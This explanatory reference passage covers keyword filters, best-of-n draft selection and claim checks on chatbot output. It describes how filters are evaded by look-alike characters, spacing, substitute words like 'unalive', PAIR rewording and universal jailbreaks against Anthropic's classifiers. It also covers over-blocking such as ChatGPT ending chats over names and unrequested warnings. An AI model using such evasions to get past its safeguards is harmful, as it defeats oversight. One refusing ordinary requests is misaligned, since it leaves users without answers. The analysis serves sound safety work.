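# Keyword filters, choosing among several drafts, and model fact-checking: three controls on what a language model's users see

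## What are the three controls, and where does each act between a request and an answer?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it a piece at a time, after training on a very large body of existing text. Companies that use these models in chatbots, search pages and help desks usually add software that inspects what a user has typed or what the model has written and can block either. This reference covers three such controls. A keyword filter blocks, alters or redirects text that contains a listed word, phrase or character pattern. Best-of-n selection has the model write several drafts of an answer and releases the one that a second model rates highest. A claim check has a model test the individual statements in an answer before the user reads it.

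None of the three controls changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sort safeguards by stage. Training safeguards shape the model itself, deployment safeguards work on the product built around it, and monitoring tools such as watermarks help trace AI-generated content after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same three groups and puts content filtering and human oversight in the deployment group. All three controls belong to deployment. Training shifts what a model tends to write wherever anyone uses it, while a control acts on one text at a time, and the company can adjust it or switch it off without changing the model. Training alone also leaves gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at inserting hostile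 instructions into a model's input still succeed about half the time.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "How many paracetamol tablets can I take in a day, and how much would be an overdose?" The pharmacy wants the chatbot to answer. Its leaflet for the 500 mg tablets gives a maximum of eight in 24 hours.

The keyword filter acts first. It compares the customer's question with a list that the pharmacy or its supplier has drawn up. The list could easily include "overdose", since people in danger type that word too. If the filter blocks the question, the customer gets a stock message instead of an answer. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this order for Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud business rents out models. Bedrock checks the input, and if the input fails, it returns the stock message, discards the model's output and charges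 only for the check.

Many products also run the same kind of filter on the finished answer. *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot platform, describes filters that can block input text before it reaches the model or the model's text before it reaches the chatbot. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models with a filter, Guard, placed between the user and the model. Every request and every answer passes through Guard, which has separate rules for each direction.

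If the question passes the keyword filter, the model writes one answer, or several drafts if the chatbot uses best-of-n selection. With four drafts, for example, two might give the correct maximum of eight, one might give ten, and one might give eight but tell the customer not to worry about going over. A model called the scorer gives each draft a number. The chatbot keeps the draft with the highest number, and the customer never sees the other three.

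The claim check comes last, on the draft that the scorer picked. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim, compares it with supplied facts and returns a score for how well the facts support the answer. Google Cloud puts the delay at under half a second, short enough to run the check on every answer. If the scorer has let the "ten tablets" draft through, the check can catch it by comparing it with the leaflet. But the check only tests whether the documents support a claim, so a false claim can pass if the leaflet is out of date.

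AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the check can run only on the output, because it needs a response to compare with the source. If a chatbot shows its answer as the model produces it, AWS warns, a user may see an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it as irrelevant. A pharmacy that wants answers checked before users read them has to hold each answer back until the check is finished.

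Few products have all three controls in this order. The safeguards in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* include word filters and grounding checks but no choice among drafts. Clark's *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian* walks through an IBM demonstration in which one model answers and a second checks the answer, which stays hidden if the second model rates it unsafe. The second model acts at the same point as a claim check, but it mainly screens for harm (hate speech, violence, leaked personal data) and could pass a polite answer that gives the wrong dose. How much of this a company has to build depends on the model it uses. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), most closed models that developers reach through a provider's interface come with some filtering, and developers who use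 open models more often have to find their own.

### Why the same question can get a good answer and then a bad one

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw depends on the words already drawn, so one unlikely word can change the rest of the answer. If "eight" has a 90% chance of following "you can take up to" and "ten" has a 4% chance, about one customer in 25 will read "ten".

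How much this matters in practice varies a lot. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four fairly small models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how often less likely words come up. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got more than one label. At the highest temperature, changing the seed alone changed the label for roughly 13–24% of prompts. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, the label still changed for 5–12%, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

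Chatbots' answers to medical questions also vary when the question is repeated, though the cause is less clear. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how diabetic patients should adjust their drugs while fasting, and repeated every question two weeks later. The two answers received the same accuracy score in 67.4% of cases. Of all 276 answers, 30 contradicted the clinical guideline or gave harmful advice. Some of the variation may come from product updates rather than random draws, and the study can't separate the two.

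However, repeated answers do not always differ. Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, repeated 19 of their Thai drug questions after 1, 7 and 14 days and found the answers unchanged, including the wrong ones. Best-of-n selection cannot help if all the drafts contain the same mistake, because the scorer has no better one to choose. In other cases, drafts can differ a lot. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases. When only the worst of the ten was counted, scores fell by about a third for the most consistent model and by two thirds for the least consistent. A patient who gets one draft at random will sometimes get the worst one, and best-of-n selection is meant to prevent this by having the scorer recognise it.

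### False alarms, misses and thresholds

Each control flags some texts and lets the rest through, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an acceptable request, draft or claim that the control flags, like the paracetamol question if the filter blocks it for the word "overdose". A miss is an unacceptable one that the control lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unacceptable.

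Many controls produce a score and act when it crosses a threshold that somebody has to choose. AWS's grounding check blocks answers that score below the threshold, for example 0.7, so raising the threshold makes the check stricter. A classifier, a trained model that gives the probability that a text is harmful, acts on texts that score above its threshold, so lowering the threshold makes it stricter. In both cases, a stricter setting means fewer misses and more false alarms.

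*CT0* (2026) tested its fast screening model on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all from a test set written in the style of attempts to get around safeguards. At a threshold of 0.3, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold therefore caught about 132 more harmful requests and wrongly flagged 20 more harmless ones. That trade-off looks favorable in a test set where harmful requests outnumber harmless ones by nearly ten to one, but a pharmacy's customers would send a very different mix of requests.

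### What happens when harm is rare

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 harmful requests, misses 100, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of its 10,890 flags, 900 are right, so its precision is about 8%.

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general formula:

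precision = (R × r) / (R × r + F × (1 − r))

Here R is the share of harmful items that the filter catches (its recall), F is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and r is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. R and F belong to the filter, and r belongs to the traffic. Holding the filter fixed at 90% and 1% and changing only the traffic gives this:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests flagged, per million | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Precision |
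|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

Test sets often look like the top row and real traffic like the bottom one, so moderators can learn little from a score on a half-and-half test set about how many wrong flags they will face. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, also calculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

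The formula also shows that cutting false alarms raises precision far more here than catching more harmful requests. A filter that caught all 1,000 harmful requests, with false alarms still at 1%, would reach a precision of only 9.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the calculation for defences against deception with false alarms at 0.1%. At the same 0.1% base rate and 90% caught, it finds a precision of 47.4%, so more than half the flags are still wrong.

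Some detectors perform worse than the 90% and 1% in the example. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployed safety detectors often need a false-alarm rate below 1%, and that one fine-tuned safety classifier caught just 40.0% of harmful items when its false-alarm rate was held to 1%. On the pharmacy's million requests, lowering the *CT0* threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 would catch 66 more harmful requests and flag about 95,000 more harmless ones. The 95,000 is too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test resembled attacks and most customers' questions don't. *Evaluating Deception* recommends correcting for this by measuring false alarms on the traffic that the control will handle.

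For a pharmacy, the correction could be up or down. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that when detectors that read a model's internal activity made few false blocks on one benchmark, they did not necessarily make few on harmless requests about the same topics as harmful ones. Its reference detectors still blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such requests. A pharmacy's customers ask about doses, drug combinations and overdoses all day, so a false-alarm rate measured on general conversation probably understates how often a filter would wrongly block them.

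### After a flag

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged text. A control can block or rewrite the text, attach a warning, redirect the user, abstain from answering, or refer the case to a person.

Blocking is the simplest action, but a false alarm then deprives the customer of the whole answer. A false alarm does less harm with rewriting. When an answer fails one of its rules, PLLuM's Guard can prompt the model for a repaired version and check it again before releasing it, or else return a fixed text. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's chatbot for questions about academic policy, in which the software corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones. Masking is a narrower kind of rewriting that replaces a name or an e-mail address with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

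Redirecting suits cases where the trigger word doesn't reliably show what the user wants. Carolina Guide suggests questions to users whose query it has rejected as out of scope, though its developers haven't yet tested whether this helps. The pharmacy could send anyone who types "overdose" to a page with the maximum daily dose and an emergency number, which would help both the worried parent and the person in danger.

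A warning marks the text but leaves it in place, so a false alarm does little harm, but a poor warning can still mislead. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, tested the double-check button that Google's Gemini had in June 2024. The button coloured a passage green if a web search found similar content, and orange if it found differing content or nothing relevant. Of the passages the researchers could check against their reference sheets, all 185 orange ones were true and four of the 985 green ones were false. In that sample, the orange highlight therefore had zero precision as a detector of false statements, and it missed all four.

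Abstention means releasing no answer because no draft, or no claim, passed the check. It is safe only in that the chatbot says nothing wrong, and it can be as inconsistent as answering. Sametinger and colleagues asked Gemini 80 questions three times each, and it refused four of them on some tries but answered them on others.

Human review handles doubtful cases best but takes the most work. At 8% precision, a pharmacist who reviews the flags opens about twelve conversations to find one harmful request. The pharmacy can improve that ratio by checking fewer things. *Evaluating Deception* suggests keeping checks for high-stakes decisions, where the base rate is higher and a false alarm is easier to justify. For example, the chatbot might send a pharmacist only the flagged answers that contain a dose.

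A company can also have a control flag texts for a while without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and recommends it for finding false alarms and misses before the control goes live. A pharmacy that ran its word list this way for a week would learn how many customers type "overdose" for the same reason as the customer with the paracetamol.

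## How does a keyword filter decide, and how is its list made?

The pharmacy's filter can block the paracetamol question only if it finds "overdose" in what the customer typed. It first normalises the text, or rewrites it in a standard form, then compares the result with its list and carries out the action assigned to any match. It does not work out what the customer wants, so its decision depends on how it matches words and which words somebody has put on the list.

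### Normalising the text

A computer treats "overdose", "Overdose" and "OVERDOSE" as three different strings, so filters usually begin by converting everything to lower case. Accents take more work because a computer can store a letter such as "ó" either as one character or as a plain "o" followed by a separate accent mark. A filter can split every accented letter into these two parts and delete the marks, which turns "óverdose" into "overdose". Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also defines a conversion to ordinary letters for variants such as the wide Latin letters that appear in Chinese and Japanese text. That conversion does not change a Cyrillic "о", which looks just like the Latin one, so a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes to catch it.

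Next, the filter turns line breaks and double spaces into single spaces and deletes invisible zero-width characters. "O v e r d o s e" still gets past it unless it also joins single letters or removes all spaces.

Normalising text more heavily helps a filter find disguised words, but it also creates matches that weren't in the original. If the filter removes accents, the Spanish word "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus). If it removes spaces and punctuation, the question "Can I take these if I feel weak, ill or dizzy?" contains "weakill", which includes "kill". The filter has to normalise its list in the same way as the text, since an entry with a capital letter or an accent would otherwise never match anything.

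### Three kinds of matching

Substring matching looks for the listed characters anywhere, including inside longer words. Whole-word matching accepts them only if there is no letter directly before or after them. A regular expression uses a small formal language to describe many variants in one pattern. For example, `\bkill(ing)?\b` matches "kill" or "killing" as a whole word, because each `\b` stands for the edge of a word and `(ing)?` stands for an optional ending.

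Suppose the pharmacy wants to catch "kill", and a customer writes, "My painkillers are killing my stomach."

| Matching | What the filter looks for | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | `kill` anywhere | "pain**kill**ers" and "**kill**ing" | Flag, two matches |
| Whole word | `kill` standing alone | Nothing | Pass |
| Regular expression | `\bkill(ing)?\b` | "**killing**" | Flag, one match |

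The customer is complaining about a side effect, so only whole-word matching gives the right result. It does so by accident, because it would also pass "I feel like killing myself". The pharmacy could write a narrower pattern, `\bkill(ing)? myself\b`, which passes the sentence about the stomach and flags the one about suicide, but somebody has to think of each such phrase in advance.

Whole-word matching also depends on finding where words end. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a filter must either use a program that estimates the boundaries or match substrings instead. A substring match can span two words. The Chinese for "24-port switch", 二十四口交换机, contains 口交, "oral sex", which is formed by the last character of "24-port" and the first character of "switch".

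A filter can check a long list about as fast as a short one. With the Aho–Corasick algorithm, a program merges all the entries into one tree, in which words that begin alike share a branch, and then reads the text once while following the tree. The reading time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, and barely on whether the list has 100 entries or 20,000. Regular expressions can be slower, and a badly written one can take very long on certain inputs, which is a reason to keep most of a list as plain words.

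### Apple's rule files

Apple Intelligence, the set of writing and image features on Apple's devices, comes with encrypted rule files known as safety overrides. In June 2025, an outside developer who goes by BlueFalconHD decrypted the files and published them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The fields in the files include "reject", "remove", "replace" and "regexReject". The first three names each describe an action, and the fourth describes rejecting text that matches a regular expression.

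A file for the pharmacy with the same four fields might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
{
  "reject":      ["lethal dose"],
  "remove":      ["As an AI language model, "],
  "replace":     {"panadol": "Panadol"},
  "regexReject": ["(?i)\\bkill(ing)? myself\\b"]
}
```

The filter rejects any text that contains "lethal dose". It deletes the stock phrase in the second line but keeps the rest of the answer, and it corrects the brand name in the third. In the last line, `(?i)` makes the program ignore capitalization, and the backslashes are doubled because a single one has a special meaning in this file format. The same program can therefore both censor and proofread, depending only on which field an entry is in.

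Apple seems to use its files for both. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called trebligdivad pointed to a file that combines many death-related terms with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. Another commenter there noticed that "unalive" didn't seem to be on the list. People on social media write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" because they expect filters to catch the ordinary words, and a fixed list will always be somewhat behind new substitutes like this.

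Different features have different lists. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader thought that at least some of the files cover what Apple's image generator refuses to draw, including slurs and insults. Another, tibpoe, compared the American and Danish lists for suggested e-mail replies. The American list blocks phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list blocks the same phrases in Danish, where tibpoe would have expected words like "migrant" or "gypsy". tibpoe concluded that Apple mainly wants to avoid bad press in America. But the lists would also match if Apple had translated one list to save work, and readers' impressions of a few files are weak evidence of Apple's motives. They do suggest that a translated list can miss what causes offence in another country.

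### Choosing the words from data

A company with examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests can count the words in each to find which ones distinguish them. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *EGS* for the Educational Guardrail System, a set of controls for chatbots that schoolchildren use. They started with about 20,000 harmful keywords, including disguised spellings. Blocking every request that contained any of them would have caused too many false alarms, so they looked for a much smaller group of keywords that were each enough reason to block a request.

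They gave each word w a score:

S(w) = [(U + α) / (U′ + α)] ÷ [(V + α) / (V′ + α)]

U is the number of unsafe texts that contain the word, and U′ is the number that don't. V and V′ are the same counts for safe texts. The score is the odds of meeting the word in an unsafe text (the first bracket) divided by the odds of meeting it in a safe one (the second). A score of 1 means the word is equally common in both. The smoothing constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in a safe text.

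With 1,000 unsafe texts, 1,000 safe texts and α = 1, three invented words would score as follows:

| Word | Unsafe texts with it | Safe texts with it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 9 | (100 / 902) ÷ (10 / 992) | 11.0 |
| B | 199 | 99 | (200 / 802) ÷ (100 / 902) | 2.2 |
| C | 10 | 0 | (11 / 991) ÷ (1 / 1,001) | 11.1 |

Word B occurs in twice as many unsafe texts as word A but scores far lower, because it also occurs in eleven times as many safe ones. The score therefore favours words that rarely appear in harmless requests over words that appear in many harmful ones. This suits a filter that blocks a request as soon as it finds a listed word, because each false alarm leaves a child without an answer.

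Word C scores as high as word A, but on much less evidence. If a single safe text had contained it, its score would have dropped to about 5.5. Smoothing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a list of 20,000 words, many of them odd spellings, will contain many words like C.

Fei and colleagues describe the score as approximating the odds that a text with the word is unsafe, but it doesn't account for the base rate of unsafe texts. Here, 99 of word A's 108 matches are unsafe, a precision of 92%. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, its precision would be about 1.1%. The score can be used to rank the words, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

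### From 20,000 words to 350

To choose a cutoff, Fei and colleagues tried blocking on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranked words. They compared the results by F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught and is high only if both are high. The top 5% did best. That is about 1,000 of the 20,000 words, but the final list has 350. Experts removed unsuitable words and added dangerous ones that the ranking had missed, partly in response to problems that came up once the system was in use. They must therefore have removed about two thirds of the words the formula picked, and more if they added many of their own.

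Phrases such as "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" can score high because they turn up in many unsafe requests, but pupils also need them for civics, law and health education. In one of the paper's examples, a pupil asks how free speech differs from hate speech. The researchers looked for phrases like these and removed them or gave them less weight. In principle, the formula should catch the problem by itself, since every harmless question about hate speech lowers the phrase's score, but only if the safe texts include enough civics questions. A company that counts words in ordinary small talk will get a list that works badly in a classroom. A pharmacy's filter would have the same problem with "overdose" unless the safe texts came from the pharmacy's customers.

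Fewer than 1% of the 350 keywords also appear among the keywords in the test sets used later, so the researchers are unlikely to have tuned the list to those tests.

The other words, more than 19,000, stay in the system but don't automatically block a request. The system uses them only after a classifier has looked at the context. The classifier splits a request into sentences, estimates the probability that each one is harmful, and gives the whole request the highest of these values. If a pupil writes five sentences with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01, the request scores 0.95. The average, 0.20, would make it look fairly harmless. Using the highest value means that padding a dangerous question with small talk doesn't lower its score. The drawback is that a long harmless request gives the classifier more sentences to misjudge.

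Requests scoring above 0.92 are blocked, and those scoring at or below 0.04 go straight to the chatbot. The researchers chose these thresholds by trying 100 values for each and keeping the pair with the best F1. Requests in between go to a guidance module, where a small model assigns each one to one of seven kinds of risk, such as bullying or dangerous substances, or to a safe fallback category, and adds matching instructions before the chatbot sees the request. A second classifier then checks the answer in blocks of 512 tokens (pieces of words) and stops the chatbot if it finds a harmful block.

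In one example, a user asks Qwen, the chatbot in the test, for urban horror stories, and it tells some. With the guidance added, it warns that such stories can cause anxiety or disturb sleep and suggests talking to a trusted adult if the user feels stressed. Fei and colleagues present this as a success, but a teacher planning a Halloween lesson might consider the warning a false alarm.

### What the tests of EGS can and can't tell about the words

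Fei and colleagues compared EGS with two models trained to screen for harm, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on seven test sets. EGS had the highest F1 on five of them. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, EGS scored 0.894 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.608. EGS's lead on the researchers' own test set (0.852 against 0.736) is less impressive because it learned from texts produced in the same way, but it also led on two outside sets about children and education.

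Qwen3Guard did better on the other two sets. On one of them, XSTest, which checks whether a system refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, EGS scored 0.904 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.951. The researchers say they made EGS stricter on purpose, because some questions that are fine for adults need more care with children. This is plausible for some questions, but we can't tell from an F1 score how many of the extra blocks were deliberate and how many were mistakes.

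EGS also improved refusals of harmful prompts from an education benchmark, though the results depend on how strictly the answers are judged. In a first evaluation, the share of answers that refused, explained the risk and offered an alternative rose from 63% to 98%. In a stricter evaluation, designed to detect harmful details accompanying a polite refusal, the share of clear refusals rose from 33% to only 64%.

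The researchers then ran an ablation, a test that turns on the parts of a system separately to measure what each contributes. The part that screens requests helped most on ToxicChat, where harmful requests tend to be direct. It helped less against PAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewording a harmful request until another model answers it. Against PAIR, the guidance module contributed most. Rewording probably removes the obvious words and lowers the classifier's estimate, so more requests fall in the middle band where guidance applies. With all its parts on, EGS cut the attack's success rate against Qwen from 74% to 6%.

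None of these results isolates the effect of the keywords. The screening part contains the 350 words, the classifier and the remaining words, and the ablation switched them on together. In the paper's example, the screening stops "How to make a bomb?", but either a listed word or the classifier could have been responsible. The closest test of the words is the comparison of the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but Fei and colleagues report only which size won, not by how much. If the 5% list beat the 10% list only slightly, the choice of words hardly matters. Measuring the list's effect would require running the classifier on the same requests with and without the list. Until then, EGS is good evidence for a way of choosing words and for screening as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the 350 words add.

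### China's keyword libraries

The Chinese government expects providers of generative AI services to have a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. These figures come from TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. Companies use it to assess a service before filing it with the authorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

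The library must cover 17 risks. Eight concern what the document calls socialist core values, and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting violence or pornography. Each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a provider can choose where the remaining 7,500 go.

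TC260-003 requires a keyword library to be comprehensive, representative and up to date, but only recommends the 10,000 keywords, the minimums per risk and the weekly update. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and failing a recommendation doesn't affect the overall result of an assessment.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same ground since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates the final text. The numbers haven't changed, but their place has:

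| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the library appears | Main text | Appendix B, "for reference" |
| Minimum size | 10,000 keywords | 10,000 keywords |
| Risks covered | 17 | 17 |
| Minimum per risk | 200 (core values), 100 (discrimination) | The same |
| Update | At least weekly | At least weekly |
| Users who keep entering banned content | Suspension or similar after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces the limit |

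The contents page of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also marks the appendix as informative. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, describes the whole standard as recommended, explaining that mandatory national standards have the prefix GB rather than GB/T. A company may still find the standard hard to ignore because, according to its introduction, it supports the filing, testing and evaluation of services that can influence public opinion.

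The main text of the new standard requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. If a model runs on a phone or another device, a safety module on the device must review the model's output with techniques such as a keyword library, which the device must update regularly when it is online. This matters because the model can work offline, when the provider's servers can't check anything. The assessment steps in Appendix B include looking for evidence that such mechanisms exist, but not counting the keywords.

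Chinese providers also use keywords outside the live service, to remove banned content from training data and to check samples of a model's answers. So a library of 10,000 words doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot refuses every request containing one of them. Both documents require providers to put together at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a random sample of at least 300. A provider that blocked every request containing any of the 10,000 words could easily fail this test, so it has a reason to keep a long list for closer inspection and a short one for blocking, as Fei and colleagues did.

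The 17 risks leave out much of what would matter to a pharmacy. Both documents list danger to a person's health and seriously inaccurate medical information among the risks of generative AI, but in groups that the keyword library doesn't have to cover. Inaccurate information, at least, is clearly left out because keywords can't identify it. "You can take up to ten tablets" and "You can take up to eight tablets" differ by one ordinary word, and a list that blocked "ten" would be useless.

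## What does a keyword filter get wrong, and do trained classifiers do better?

A keyword filter raises false alarms because most words have more than one use, and it misses harmful requests because people can ask for the same thing in many different words.

Suppose the pharmacy's list contains "overdose", "poison" and "kill". The filter blocks "My son may have taken an overdose, who do I call?", even though that question is probably urgent. It also blocks a customer who wants a shampoo that will kill head lice. But it passes "I don't want to wake up tomorrow. How many of these would it take?", because every word is ordinary. The pharmacy could add "wake up" to the list, but then it would block people who ask about sleeping tablets. A keyword filter has no threshold to adjust, so the pharmacy can only add or remove entries, and an entry that prevents some misses will usually cause some false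 alarms.

An English keyword list also misses words in other languages, such as "przedawkowanie", the Polish for "overdose", so the pharmacy needs a list for each language its customers write in. Merging those lists into one would create new false alarms. "Gift" is German for "poison", so a filter that ignores case would block a customer who asks in English about gift sets.

### The names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

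A keyword filter can't identify a false claim, so a company that wants to use one to stop its chatbot from making false claims about somebody has to block the person's name altogether. OpenAI seems to have done this in ChatGPT.

Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended their ChatGPT conversations. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that if a user typed the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and closed the chat. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

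The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre that Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT broke down on questions whose answer was his name. The block must therefore have checked the model's text as well as the user's.

Hood's name has the clearest history. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and was never charged with a crime. About a month after he threatened to sue for defamation, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed when his name came up.

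There is less evidence about why the other names were blocked. Turley, a law professor, says that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Zittrain had made no complaint or request, and nobody has found a reason for blocking Faber, a television presenter. Techdirt concludes that OpenAI blocks names to avoid nuisance legal threats. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, commented under the article that the filter dates from April 2023 and exists to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. Either explanation fits Hood and Turley, but Zittrain's case remains unexplained.

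Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a syndicated New York Times report, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who would not comment on individual cases but said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI said only that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection and that the company had fixed the mistake. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, the name worked again by Tuesday 3 December, while the other five still produced the error.

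OpenAI didn't say that the tool was a keyword filter, but it behaved like one. It responded to an exact name with the same message in any context, and the fix unblocked one name and left the others blocked, as deleting one entry from a list would. ChatGPT's explanations don't help identify the cause. Its reply to The Independent listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible causes, and its reply to the New York Times was that it wasn't sure. If the filter was separate from the model, the model had no record of what the filter did and could only produce a plausible guess.

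OpenAI also didn't say which David Mayer it had wanted to protect, if any. One candidate is a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias, and Deccan Herald reports that this thwarted the historian's travel plans and got his payments frozen. The watch list had the same weakness as a keyword filter, since an entry for one David Mayer catches everyone with that name.

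The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the bribery story, but it also blocked every true statement about him. Because the filter ended the whole chat, a lecturer who pasted in a reading list with a book by Zittrain would have lost the conversation. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by replacing only the sentence with the name in it.

### What a classifier does differently

A classifier scores the whole text. During training, a program runs it on many examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores mostly agree with the labels. The word "kill" may still raise a message's score, but "shampoo" and "head lice" in the same sentence can lower it. "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" can score high even though it contains no listed words, if the training examples included enough messages like it.

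The drawback of a trained classifier is that nobody can look up its rule. A pharmacist can read a word list and know what it will block, but a classifier's score depends on millions or billions of weights acting together, so the only sure way to find out how it rates a message is to run it. A harmless rewording can move the score across the threshold. If a customer asks why the chatbot blocked a question, the company may only be able to answer that the question scored 0.93 and the limit was 0.92. The company can retrain the classifier with that question added to the examples, but the new version may get other questions wrong.

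### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and few companies have enough real ones for the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes having a language model write them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the model may and may not help with. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes large numbers of requests and answers of each kind, and the company varies their language and style. It uses these texts to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. To reduce false alarms, it also trains both on harmless questions from a contractor.

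Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype by finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. This set had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for a real product.

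The company therefore built a milder version and tested it on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get around safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was few enough that Anthropic could not rule out chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

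A public trial in February 2025 went less well. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The attackers benefited from a grading program that immediately showed whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and from Anthropic leaving the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Reading the answer together with the request

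In the first version, one classifier read the request and the other read only the answer, but some answers are harmful only in context. "Yes, that would be enough" is fine if the user asked whether one packet will last the week, but harmful if they asked about poisoning a neighbour. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both. It scores the request, then keeps scoring the answer alongside the request, a few tokens at a time.

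A high-risk failure was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The earlier design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but the numbers are small. At the earlier rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four failures instead of two. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

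### A cheap check on everything and a strong check on a few

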